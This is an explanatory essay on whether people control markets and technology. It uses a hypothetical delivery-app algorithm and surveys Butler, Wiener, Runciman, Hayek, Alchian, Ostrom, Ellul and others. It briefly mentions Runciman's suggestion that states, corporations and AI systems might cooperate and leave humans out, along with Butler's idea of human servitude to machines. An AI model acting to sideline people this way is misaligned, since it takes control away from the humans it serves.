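# Do people direct markets and technology, or are they directed by them? Agency and control in systems of humans and AI

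## What does it mean to ask whether people use a system or are used by it?

Markets, companies, online platforms and the development of artificial intelligence are socio-technical systems, in which large numbers of people, organisations and machines interact to produce results that none of them produces alone. Writers have argued since at least the nineteenth century over who or what directs these systems. Some hold that machines and institutions are tools people use for their own ends, while others hold that these tools have come to arrange the lives of the people who made them. The dispute often comes down to whether we use the system or the system uses us, which is several questions in one.

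### A food-delivery platform

A hypothetical company runs a food-delivery app in one city. Customers order dinner on their phones. Three hundred restaurants cook it and pay the company a commission, and about six hundred riders deliver it by bicycle for a fee per trip. A dispatch algorithm, the program that matches orders to riders, predicts how long each trip should take and shows the customer that time. Managers decide what the program should optimise, and they have chosen short delivery times because a rival app has just opened. The shareholders who own the company have so far only put money into it, because it loses a little on every order.

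During the first year the riders begin to run red lights. Nobody at head office asked them to. The program predicts the length of a trip from recent trips on the same route. Suppose the route takes twelve minutes at a lawful pace, and a few riders in a hurry run the lights and do it in ten. The prediction drops to eleven. A rider who takes twelve now counts as late, and the program offers late riders fewer orders, so the twelve-minute riders start to run red lights too. Their faster times enter the record and the prediction drops again. By winter the prediction is ten minutes and there are more accidents.

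One way to interpret the question of who is using whom is to ask who benefits. It is mostly the customers, who get a quick dinner for less than it costs to provide. The shareholders are losing money. Some restaurants have gained orders, while others pay a commission without having gained any. Whether the riders benefit depends on the comparison. A rider who would otherwise have no job is better off with this one, but the same rider is worse off than a year ago, when riders had twelve minutes for the route. Claims about who benefits always depend on a baseline, which people often leave unstated.

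If we ask instead whose actions bring about the result, the answer is the riders and the program together, because the riders' own fast trips shortened the predictions they are now under pressure to meet. The managers did nothing all year after setting the target, and the predictions fell without any further action from them.

Yet if we ask whose goals explain the result, the obvious answer is the managers'. A fair test is to imagine changing the goal. If the managers had told the program never to predict a time shorter than a lawful ride would take, the spiral would not have started. The riders have goals too, chiefly to earn a living, but people also have that goal in jobs where nobody runs red lights, so it leaves most of the story unexplained. This doesn't mean the managers wanted accidents, since a goal can explain a result that nobody who held it wanted.

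The remaining question is who could stop or redirect the process. A single rider who logs off has little effect, because another rider takes the order, and so does a single customer who cooks at home. The managers could lengthen the predicted times, but if customers then left for the rival app, the shareholders might well replace them. The shareholders could decide to bear that loss, since it is their money. Someone outside the platform could probably provide the cheapest remedy. The city council could require both apps to allow a minimum time per kilometre, and then neither would lose customers to the other by slowing down.

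The customers benefit, the riders and the program cause the result, the managers' goals explain it, and the shareholders or the council could end it. Two people can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the company "uses" its riders, if one is thinking of who benefits and the other of who could stop it.

### Influence, control and the word "used"

The riders have a great deal of influence on this platform and almost no control of it. Influence means making a difference to what a system does, intended or not. Every rider has some, because every trip goes into the platform's predictions. Control is stronger. It means being able to set a system's direction, or to stop or redirect it, on purpose and without losing more than one can bear. Six hundred riders could halt the platform this evening if they all stopped work, but each would have to give up a week's income and trust the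 other 599 to do the same. A union and a strike fund would reduce what each rider stood to lose, and so give the riders some control. Control therefore comes in degrees, and it can pass from one party to another without any change to the software.

Much of what the parties have to deal with is order that nobody planned. Around six in the evening, riders gather at one crossroads because offers come faster there. The owner of a noodle bar sees how quickly its neighbours' orders leave and moves the kitchen to the same corner. More orders then start there, and more riders wait there. This is self-organisation, in which order arises from the parts responding to one another without a central plan. The gathering has no purpose of its own, although everyone in it does. The managers may first learn of it from a map of their own data.

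In co-evolution, two parties repeatedly change under pressure from each other. Suppose the riders discover that the program raises the fee on an order when several of them decline it, so they start to decline more often. The engineers respond by having the program rank frequent decliners lower, and the riders then set up a group chat to take turns declining. The platform has also changed its customers if they come to expect dinner within half an hour. That would become co-evolution if their new impatience led the company to shorten its delivery times again.

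The word "used" implies a purpose, which none of these definitions mentions. A carpenter uses a hammer as a means to an end, so saying that the riders are used implies that they serve the purposes of some user, whether a person or something else. There may be no such user. If there is one, it may be a person inside the system, in the ordinary sense that the managers use the riders to win customers. It may also be the company itself, if an organisation can have aims beyond those of its members, a possibility for which philosophers and computer scientists have devised formal tests of agency.

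A system of that last kind can still harm people and shape them, even though it has no purpose. A traffic jam can delay every driver by an hour without benefiting anyone. Drivers who sit in it daily may leave home earlier, change jobs or move house. On the platform, riders who spend two years racing the predictions will probably come to judge a safe gap between cars differently, though no one set out to change their judgment.

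How people can respond to being used depends on whether the user has purposes. If it does, they can bargain with it, sue it, vote it out or buy it out. If they are caught in a process that has no purposes, there is nobody to persuade, and reformers have to change the rules and prices that keep it going. People mistake each case for the other. A council might look for the manager who ordered the riders through red lights when no manager gave that order. A company that blames "the algorithm" is drawing attention away from the managers who chose the algorithm's target.

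### Butler, Wiener and Runciman

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, put the question in a form that later authors kept returning to. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, after plants and animals. He wrote that usefulness to people determines which kinds of machine continue, as natural selection does for plants and animals. People were therefore breeding their own successors, and would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people well, because they depended on them for repair, fuel and above all reproduction. If mankind died out, he thought, machines would fare as badly as the people of Britain would if they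 lost all their animals and could import nothing, or even worse. But more people were spending their lives tending machines every day, and Butler thought this could end only in people's subjection to them. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that anyone who objected that this was impossible was proving that the servitude had already begun.

The letter was the first part Butler wrote of what became his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a remote country whose people have destroyed their machinery. In the chapters on *The Machines*, the narrator translates the treatise that persuaded them, which takes the letter's argument further. The treatise argues that machines have made man what he is as much as man has made machines. It claims that the driver of a steam engine is not much freer than the engine. The engine has no will of its own and must run when the steam is up, whereas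 the driver can stop it when he pleases, but he can choose to stop only at points that other people have fixed for him, or when something blocks the line. He obeys his employers because they supply him with food and warmth, much as they supply the engine with coal and water, and he too stops working if they withhold these. The treatise adds that society could not simply give up steam, because it had let its population grow in reliance on steam power, and losing it suddenly would be like doubling the population without any more food.

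He also predicted that few people would resist, because the change would be too gradual to shock anyone and most would accept any arrangement that gave them better food and clothing at a lower price. Some of his countrymen argued openly that a well-kept servant of the machines would be better off than a free man was now. He did not dispute the comfort but still objected to the servitude, so he treated who benefits and who rules as separate questions. He proposed destroying every invention of the past three hundred years. Butler gave the opposite case to a second Erewhonian writer, who held that machines are only extra limbs. A spade lengthens the digger's forearm, and a train is a giant's foot that five hundred passengers can own together. On this account people are always the users, although even this writer feared that machines would shelter the weak from competition until the human body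 wasted away. It is hard to tell from the satire alone how seriously Butler meant any of this. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, he regretted that some reviewers had read the machine chapters as an attempt to reduce Darwin's theory to absurdity.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, at first thought Butler's danger remote. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he answered a Dominican friar named Dubarle, who had imagined a governing machine that would gather data on production and opinion and work out the state's best move. Wiener thought such a machine far too crude to take power itself. He worried instead that some people would use it to increase their control over the rest, or that political leaders would govern by methods as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine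 had devised them. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He also applied the word machine to organisations, arguing that when an army, a laboratory or a corporation employs people as "cogs and levers and rods", they are parts of a machine even though they are human.

By 1960, when he published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in *Science*, Wiener took Butler's prediction more seriously. Checkers programs that learned from experience could now beat the people who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction. He rejected the common belief that people can always correct a machine because they made it. To correct a machine, people need a way to change its course, and they need to know in time that they should use it. He compared lacking that knowledge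 to ataxia, a nervous disease in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because no signals tell him where his limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped the line six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. The article ends with the opposite problem in science, which develops so slowly that an individual scientist sees only a small part of the process and can hardly judge whether it serves the ends he cares about.

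In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, argues that modern states, which date from the seventeenth century, and modern corporations, which date from the eighteenth and nineteenth, are powerful artificial agents that people built and have lived among ever since. He begins with Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) described the state as an automaton, an artificial man larger and stronger than the natural men who compose it. On Runciman's reading, Hobbes's state had no intelligence beyond that of its members, but it could act on a scale that none of them could match, and it was meant to work whether wise people or fools were in charge.

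Runciman holds that this indifference to personnel makes modern states and corporations resemble machines and explains how they spread. Their forms can be copied between countries and still work, as they do in Denmark and South Korea, which have little else in common. He calls the resulting transformation, with its long lives and economic growth, the "First Singularity", after the term futurists use for a coming upheaval through AI. States and corporations then supplied the power that made AI possible. On his view, the possible users of the delivery platform would also include the company itself, which could replace every rider, manager and shareholder within ten years and carry on as before. Runciman leaves open whether such a body has a mind or a will. But he insists that something other than its members is at work, and that people who forget this risk excusing states and corporations for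 the choices they make on everyone's behalf. He expects states and corporations to compete for control of AI, but also raises the possibility that they and AI systems will cooperate with one another and leave human beings out.

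## How can a market produce results that nobody in it chose?

Unlike the states and corporations that Runciman describes, the markets in which they buy and sell had no founders. Yet in a market, thousands of strangers may cut their use of a metal in the same month, or every firm in an industry may end up poorer, without anyone having planned it. Economists have explained such results by the information that prices carry, by the survival of some firms and not others, and by traps in which each firm's best move harms them all.

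### The price of tin

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek started from the fact that no single person has the knowledge needed to run an economy. He had in mind details such as which cargo steamer is about to sail half empty, or which machine is idle. A central planner would lack these details because they change daily and official statistics leave them out, since statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. People on the spot know them but don't know what is happening everywhere else, so they need some way to fit their decisions to everyone else's.

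Hayek illustrates this with tin. Suppose that a source of tin fails, or that somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. The few buyers who know about it bid up the price of the remaining tin. A can manufacturer who knows only that tin now costs more moves some production to glass jars. The manufacturer doesn't need to know whether supply fell or demand rose, because the right response is the same. The extra demand for glass raises its price, so other users of glass look for substitutes. Eventually tens of thousands of people are using less tin "without an order being issued", and perhaps only a handful of them know why.

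This is self-organisation, like the riders' gathering at the crossroads, but prices let it work between people who never see each other. Hayek insisted that nobody designed the price system, and that people stumbled upon it and learned to use it without fully understanding it. He thought that if someone had invented it, people would have acclaimed it as one of the great triumphs of the human mind. He also conceded that the adjustments are never perfect, and that they work less well when prices are slow to change.

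In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–1979), Hayek also argued that a market order has no ends of its own, unlike an organisation such as a firm, which serves the ends of whoever runs it. In his view, a market helps the people in it pursue many separate ends without having to agree on them. If he is right, it makes no sense to ask what the market was trying to do when tin became more expensive, although some philosophers would want to apply a formal test of agency to the market before agreeing.

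Prices, including the price of tin in this example, reflect only the costs that somebody has to pay. If a smelter poisons a river and owes nothing to the people downstream, its tin will be as cheap as if the river were clean, and the can manufacturer will buy just as much of it. Prices also reflect people's needs only to the extent that they have money to spend on them. So Hayek's argument explains how people can coordinate without a coordinator, but it doesn't show that most of them would have chosen the result.

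### Firms that survive without knowing why

The can manufacturer in Hayek's story at least understands his own part in it, since he means to save money. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the American economist Armen Alchian (1950) asked what would be left of economics if nobody understood even that much. He attacked the textbook assumption that firms maximise their profits. When the future is uncertain, each decision has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit but a larger risk of ruin than another, and a firm can't choose between them just by aiming to "maximise profits".

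Alchian temporarily assumed that people had no foresight, to see what could be explained without it. He imagined thousands of travellers driving out of Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that before long all the cars still moving will be on that road, although no driver chose it for the petrol. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, a different set of drivers will keep going, and the traffic pattern will change even though no driver has changed course. An observer might credit the drivers who kept going with good judgment, when they were lucky.

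Firms, on this account, need profits as the cars need petrol. Those that make a profit continue and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. This selection can change an industry even when none of its firms change. Alchian applied the idea to a rise in wages. Every businessman who answers an economist's questionnaire may truthfully say that he has not adjusted his workforce. But the firms that already employed fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, and more of them survive. If five workshops employ ten people per machine and five employ six, and the higher wage bankrupts three of the labour-heavy ones, the average falls from eight workers per machine to about seven, although no surviving owner has changed his workforce.

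A firm's long survival is not evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years. Some of the world's oldest companies may also have survived by chance.

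He then allowed for some purposeful behavior. Real managers copy whatever successful firms appear to have in common, such as a customary markup or style of advertising, and some innovate by accident because they copy badly. Imitation among firms is roughly analogous to heredity among organisms, and innovation to mutation.

Economists have drawn different lessons from Alchian's argument. The common reading, given in his biography on the economics reference site Econlib, is that the firms that survive are those that came close to maximising profits, by luck or by design, so economists can keep assuming that firms maximise profits even if no manager does the calculations. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, put more weight on his claim that firms cannot act as rational maximisers at all, and credit the market environment with "adopting" the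 firms that fit it. The historical study *One analogy can hide another* (2009) points out that evolutionary economists and defenders of the maximising assumption both prize Alchian's article.

Alchian's text supports the weaker reading better. He stressed that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, and has to beat only its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. He also doubted that firms reach the best position by trial and error. He compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would have to go down first. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that even the weaker claim needs more support. If a firm succeeded by accident, it isn't clear what other firms could learn from it or what would make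 it repeat the behaviour, and there is little selection where competition is weak. Survivors should therefore resemble profit-maximisers only where competition is strong, successful habits persist, and some firm has happened to try something close to the best policy.

Even so, selection could explain the delivery platform's accidents without the managers having a goal of fast delivery. Suppose a city has twenty delivery apps whose managers set predicted times at random, and customers prefer a quick dinner. After a year, most of the remaining apps will be ones with short predictions, even if no manager intended to hurry anyone. If one manager had insisted on safe times, the set of surviving apps would probably have been different, but riders in the city would have gone through red lights about as often.

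### A trap for two firms

Alchian's travellers can't see what is coming. In a competitive trap, everyone can see it perfectly well and they still can't avoid it.

Two hypothetical insurance companies each use software to decide claims and employ staff to review the decisions before claimants receive them. Each can keep the review or drop it. Dropping it saves wages, so a company that does so alone can cut its premiums and take customers from the other. If both drop it, neither gains customers, and both pay for mistakes the staff would have caught. The table shows each company's yearly profit in millions.

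| | Second company keeps review | Second company drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **First company keeps review** | 3 each | First gets 1, second gets 4 |
| **First company drops review** | First gets 4, second gets 1 | 2 each |

If the second company keeps its review, the first earns 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping it. If the second drops its review, the first earns 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping it. The first company therefore does better by dropping its review, whatever the second does. The second faces the same numbers, so both drop their reviews and earn 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each that they had at the start. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies need not be greedy, since a company that cares only about avoiding bankruptcy might make the same choice.

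Now suppose a regulator charges any company that drops its review a penalty of 2. A company that drops its review alone earns 4 minus 2, or 2, which is less than the 3 it would earn by keeping it. If both drop their reviews, each earns 0, and either could earn 1 by keeping its review instead. Each company now does better to keep its review whatever the other does, so both keep their reviews and earn 3. Neither pays the penalty, and each earns 1 more than it would without it.

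The penalty works because it exceeds 1, the amount a company gains by dropping in either case. Offenders must also be likely enough to be caught. If inspectors catch only four in ten, a penalty of 2 averages 0.8 per offender, which is less than the gain of 1, so companies again benefit from dropping.

The companies might also escape this outcome without a regulator if they expect to compete for many years. Each could threaten to drop its own review for good if the other ever does. A company that dropped its review first would then gain 1 in the first year and lose 1 in every year after, so a patient company would keep its review. But the threat works only if each company notices when the other drops its review, and carrying it out would hurt both.

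Whether anyone should want to end a trap depends on whom it harms, since people outside the game may benefit from it. The same numbers could describe two shops deciding whether to hold their prices or cut them. Each cuts, and both earn less than if they had held firm, but their customers get cheaper goods. If the shops escape the trap by agreeing to hold their prices, they form a cartel under the law in many countries. In the insurance case, claimants whom the software wrongly refuses bear much of the harm, and the table doesn't include them.

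### *Meditations on Moloch*

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is the most widely read general statement of the trap. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for whatever fills the world with prisons and smokestacks. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. He doesn't think Moloch exists, but he uses the name because treating the system as an agent makes it easier to notice how unlike an agent it is.

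In Alexander's general form, people compete for something, and a chance arises to get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance do well, and those who refuse lose out or disappear. Once everyone left has taken it, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. This can repeat until there is nothing left to trade away. In one of his examples, rats on a fertile island spend their spare time on art until the population reaches the limit of the food supply. Some rats then abandon art and spend the time looking for food. They raise more young, and after some generations no rat makes art. Unlike the insurers, the artistic rats don't have to change their minds for this to happen, because they can simply die out. Alexander's general form therefore combines the two-firm game with Alchian's selection.

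Alexander also counts a different kind of case as a trap. In an imaginary country, every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must kill anybody who disobeys, objects or fails to help with the killing. All the citizens hate the rule but obey it because they fear each other. If they all stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again, so they need to agree only once. The two insurers need something that lasts, such as the penalty, because even if they restored their reviews together, each would still have a reason to drop its own. A reformer who confuses the two cases will either stop too soon or set up an unnecessary inspectorate.

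Alexander gave four reasons why these traps haven't made the whole world terrible. Sometimes resources are so plentiful that people can waste some of them. Physical limits matter too, since a slave-owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Competition itself often serves people, because a coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers. People also coordinate through governments, guilds, religions, friendships and codes of honour. He feared that technology would weaken most of these restraints. For instance, a plantation with robots to pick its coffee wouldn't need to attract workers. His argument about workers resembles later ones about humans losing influence to AI.

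One reply is that people are not as selfish as the argument requires. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that avoiding the trap would take little more than lowering the assumed selfishness from 100% to 95%. That isn't enough in the insurance game, where a company that drops its review gains 1 and costs its rival 2. It would keep the review only if it cared about its rival's profits at least half as much as its own. But a little concern can be enough when the harm is spread over many people. If dropping the review gained a company 1 and cost each of forty others 1, a 5% weight on their losses would stop it, because 5% of 40 is 2, which exceeds the gain. So the reply works only for traps where the total harm to others is large enough relative to the gain.

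### Elinor Ostrom's fishers and farmers

Alexander often contrasts what people could arrange from a god's-eye view with what they can do from within the system. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying what people do from within, when they share common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. It is hard to keep users out of these resources, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders who share an open pasture will ruin it, because each gains the whole profit from an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. Many officials concluded that governments must impose rules from outside.

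In her 2009 Nobel lecture, Ostrom described how her group screened more than 500 case studies to test this. Only a small share had enough information to compare. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a higher proportion than among the 12 that government agencies ran. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish and how, while 11 had no organisation. Some of the fishing groups were therefore caught in the trap, but most had found a way to limit it.

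Her laboratory experiments help to explain the difference. Eight people each divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one that paid less per token as the group put more into it. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the shared investment. Standard theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, whether or not they could talk. Players who could not talk or see each other's choices put in even more. When the experimenters let them talk, they overused the shared investment less and earned more, although nothing bound them to what they had said.

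The fishery at Alanya, on the Mediterranean coast of Turkey, was small enough for the fishers to agree on rules among themselves. *Local Level Management and the Commons Problem* (Berkes 1986) describes it in the late 1970s, when about a hundred registered fishers worked there from 45 small boats. Some places along the shore are much better for nets than others, so without rules every crew has a reason to race for the best ones. The fishers instead drew up a list of named sites, spaced so that the crews' nets would not interfere with each other. Before each season they met, listed everyone who wanted to take part, and drew lots for the starting sites. From September to January each boat moved one site east every day, so the crews took turns at the good ones. The fishers deposited a copy of the agreement with the mayor and the local police.

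The rotation makes cheating easy to catch. A crew that goes to a good site out of turn will probably find another boat there, whose crew has been waiting for that day and has good reason to object. The fishers therefore monitor one another with almost no extra effort. Their rule serves the same purpose as the penalty in the insurance game, but the fishers made the rule themselves.

Ostrom looked for particular rules that would explain success and didn't find any. Her group counted 27 different rules just for deciding who may use a resource. Long-lived arrangements did share some broader features:

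- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most of the people affected can take part in changing the rules.
- Those who watch over the users and the resource are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
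- The government accepts their right to make rules.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, the users' organisation fits into larger ones.

She found no group that relied on the threat to stop cooperating forever, which theorists had often proposed as the solution. Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed about a hundred studies that had applied her list, and roughly two thirds of those studies supported it.

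Ostrom also reported that fishers at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, also on Turkey's coast, never established effective rules and lost their profits to overcrowding. In Chile, according to Oceanbites' *The case of the functioning fishery*, 29 communities took on managing their surf-clam beaches between 1997 and 2015. Only three of the fisheries were still operating in 2015, and only one of those had landed clams continuously. The rest closed after long periods without a catch. The closures may have had as much to do with the clams as with the rules, but they show that giving users the right to manage a resource isn't enough to sustain it. *Co-management of small-scale fisheries in the Eastern Mediterranean* (Krause, Kuran and Ünal, 2025), a study of a protected bay in Turkey, again identifies monitoring and enforcement as necessary.

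Ostrom's evidence refutes the idea that people inside a trap can never change its rules. It is a weaker objection to Alexander's argument, because he had listed coordination among the things that limit traps. His examples also tend to be larger than hers. The fishers of Alanya knew one another, could count the boats and expected to meet again the next morning. Companies in a world market often can't watch each other's decisions, and new ones can enter from countries whose governments have made no agreement. Their situation is closer to that of the silent players in the laboratory. Ostrom thought that whether people can change their own situation was a factual question to be settled case by case, and that seems right.

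### Intention and control

We therefore can't infer an intention from a market's result. Tin users economise without wanting to help whoever needs the tin more, and the insurers drop their reviews even though both prefer a world with reviews. Good intentions throughout an industry don't guarantee a good result either, if the firms that act on them lose customers to the firms that don't. Replacing the managers would achieve little, because their successors would face the same table of profits. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "agent-agnostic" for processes that continue in this way regardless of who fills the roles.

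Yet people may be able to control a result that nobody chose. The traffic out of Chicago follows the petrol, so whoever decides where the petrol goes can affect the traffic. A government that taxes the smelter's pollution changes the price of tin for every user without having to know who they are. In the insurance game, the regulator needs only a penalty above 1 and a decent chance of catching offenders. Each of them only has to change the conditions under which everyone chooses, without foreseeing or directing what each person will do.

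The mechanisms don't settle whether anybody can do this at a bearable cost. The insurers' regulator may itself be in a trap if insurers can move to a country with laxer rules and take their taxes with them. Alexander considered the case for a single ruler who faces no competition, but real monarchs have to compete for the loyalty of their generals and officials. When developers of advanced AI say they would slow down if their rivals did, they are describing the insurance game, and it is still an open question who could set the penalty and who would catch the offenders.

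## Does technology follow a course of its own?

Some writers on technology think that it develops along a course of its own, and that the inventors, buyers and governments who seem to choose it could hardly have done otherwise. Philosophers call this view technological determinism. On this view, people have even less control than the two insurers in the competitive trap, who do decide whether to keep their reviewers, even though their profits make the decision predictable.

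### Jacques Ellul and the one best way

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean any method adopted for its efficiency, including filing systems and propaganda as well as machines. He thought that people had once been free to choose tools for many reasons besides efficiency, and free to leave their society's methods behind if they disliked them, as hermits did in the Roman Empire. He believed that both freedoms had disappeared since the eighteenth century. Victorian manufacturers, for example, put cast-iron flowers on their sewing machines but soon gave them up as a waste.

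Jacques Ellul argued that once engineers have measured the available methods, the most efficient one wins automatically. In his view, people no more choose between a better and a worse method than they choose whether 4 is greater than 3. The person who appears to choose is only "a device for recording effects and results", and a machine could do the same job. Technical methods then displace all others, because people who refuse them lose to people who use them. He thought, for example, that a country that answers propaganda with education will be beaten, so it has to reply with propaganda of its own.

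Ellul also held that technique grows without anyone planning it. The internal-combustion engine made the car and the submarine possible. Kitchen waste-disposal units polluted rivers, so engineers had to find new ways to purify water. His two laws were that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and that it tends to grow geometrically, since each new technique can combine with earlier ones. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, though most pairs are useless.

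His best evidence is simultaneous invention. By 1939, he noted, researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, France and the United States had made about equal progress towards putting nuclear fission to use. This is good evidence that no single inventor was necessary, but weaker evidence that nobody could have decided otherwise, because the American government still had to spend about two billion dollars to get a bomb.

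The comparison of 4 with 3 works only if people have already agreed on what to count. Ellul considered manufacturers who concentrated production in huge plants and later dispersed it. He denied that this was a real choice, because they had merely found the big plants less efficient from another point of view. But somebody had to adopt that other point of view. On the delivery platform, a ten-minute trip is more efficient than a twelve-minute one if the managers count minutes, but less efficient if they count injured riders. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, reports that Gerard Piel, the editor of Scientific American, told an early conference on Ellul's argument that Ellul's concept of technique was too broad. This is a serious problem, because if building large plants and breaking them up are both examples of technique, it is hard to say what would count against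 the theory.

Ellul made one prediction that can be checked, which was that technique would destroy capitalism because capitalism held it back. He based this on companies that bought patents on new machines to keep them out of use. Seventy years later, capitalism has outlasted the Soviet Union, which he described as committed to adopting all technical progress.

### Reverse adaptation

The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) defended a more modest version in *Autonomous Technology*. According to *Reframing Technocracy*, he wanted people to ask "what governs?" as well as "who governs?". People want things and make decisions at every stage, so he denied that technology runs itself. But in a large technical system, most people take part at only one point. An electricity customer, for example, uses the power but had no say in what the grid is for or how engineers designed it.

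Winner argued that in these conditions people often adjust their ends to fit the available means, instead of first deciding what they want and then looking for a tool. He called this reverse adaptation. For example, people who want to get about come to want cars, and then to need motorways. His clearest example is the American college entrance test, which a computer scored from pencil marks. The test couldn't measure writing, so pupils practised other things, and teachers warned the testing organisation that schools would stop valuing writing unless the test required it.

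An organisation that has achieved its purpose can look for a new one in order to survive. After the moon landings, the American space agency NASA had thousands of skilled people and no comparable task for them. It proposed a space shuttle, a new type of aircraft, trips to the planets and colonies on asteroids. Winner thought the real argument for all of these was to keep the team together. He conjectured that if a society considers an organisation important, it will support whatever new purpose the organisation needs to survive, even if the purpose has little value. The organisation's engineers, its contractors and the politicians in whose districts they work all have reasons to keep it going, so this can happen without the organisation having desires of its own.

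The conjecture was only partly right about NASA itself. The agency got its shuttle, but Congress cut its share of the federal budget from more than 4% in 1966 to about 1% by 1975.

A change in what people want is not always a loss. Someone who buys a telephone and discovers the pleasure of talking to distant friends has learned something, and it would be odd to say that the telephone had subverted her purposes. The test is a more troubling case because the teachers still thought writing mattered but expected to stop teaching it. Reverse adaptation is easiest to show when people still value the old end but no longer act on it.

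### The techno-capital machine

Other writers think that technology has a direction and welcome it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *What Technology Wants* (2010) that all the world's technologies form one connected system, which he named the "technium". He claimed that it tends towards more complexity, more diversity and more choices for people. By "wants" he meant these tendencies, not conscious wishes. Like Ellul, he relied on simultaneous invention as evidence, but he thought people had more influence. In his view, something like the telephone was bound to arrive, but its design and ownership were not predetermined. He believed that bans only postpone a technology, and he admired the Amish, who try out new devices and decide as a community which to keep. Their example is hard to reconcile with Ellul's view that no social group could resist technology.

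In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) calls technology and markets together a "techno-capital machine", a term he credits to the English philosopher Nick Land. He argues that new technology lowers prices, which leaves people money to spend on other things, and that this spending pays for more new technology. Andreessen believes that this upward spiral never ends. He also says that the machine "works for us" and that people have always been the masters of technology.

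In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land argues that commerce and industry stimulate each other in a runaway process. He contrasts this with a thermostat, which corrects any change in temperature. He writes that the process has no purpose except its own growth, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". According to Epoch Magazine, he increasingly treats the usual subjects of economic history, such as trade, empire and law, as surface effects of this process.

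Andreessen's main evidence that the machine serves people is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, while everyone else gets the rest. Even if the estimate is right, people could benefit from the process without being able to stop it. Samuel Butler had already imagined people living comfortably as servants of the machines. Andreessen also complains that President Nixon called in 1973 for a thousand nuclear power plants by 2000 and the country never built them. If so, voters, regulators and investors held back a technology that he thinks would have brought large benefits, which is hard to reconcile with a spiral that never ends.

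Land offers images instead of measurements, and he doesn't explain why the feedback he describes should never weaken. His point about time is more useful. He thinks the process speeds up while institutions deliberate at the same pace, so they decide too late. Wiener had made a similar point about machines that people can't correct in time. But even if this is so, people could in principle regain some control, for instance by agreeing in advance when to stop.

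### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur used simple arithmetic to model positive feedback in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies compete in a market, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment.

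Suppose that half the buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, while the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value, perhaps because there are more repair shops or more people to exchange files with. If A has *a* adopters and B has *b*, a buyer who naturally prefers B will still choose A when

8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, which means *a* − *b* > 20.

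So once A leads by more than 20 adopters, both groups choose A. Every sale then increases A's lead, and B never gets another customer, a result called lock-in. If B gets more than 20 ahead, the market locks in to B instead.

Until one technology's lead passes the threshold, all buyers choose their own favourites, and each purchase raises or lowers A's lead by one, as if by a coin toss. Chance eventually takes one technology past the threshold, after 441 buyers on average. According to *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the order in which the same people arrive can influence the outcome.

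The better technology does not always win. If the second group valued B at 11 instead of 10, the average buyer would be better off in a market where everyone used B. A would now need a lead of 31 to lock in, and B would need only 21. Yet A would still win about 40% of the time (21 chances in 52). This contradicts Ellul's view that the most efficient method always prevails, but people would have no more control than he thought they had.

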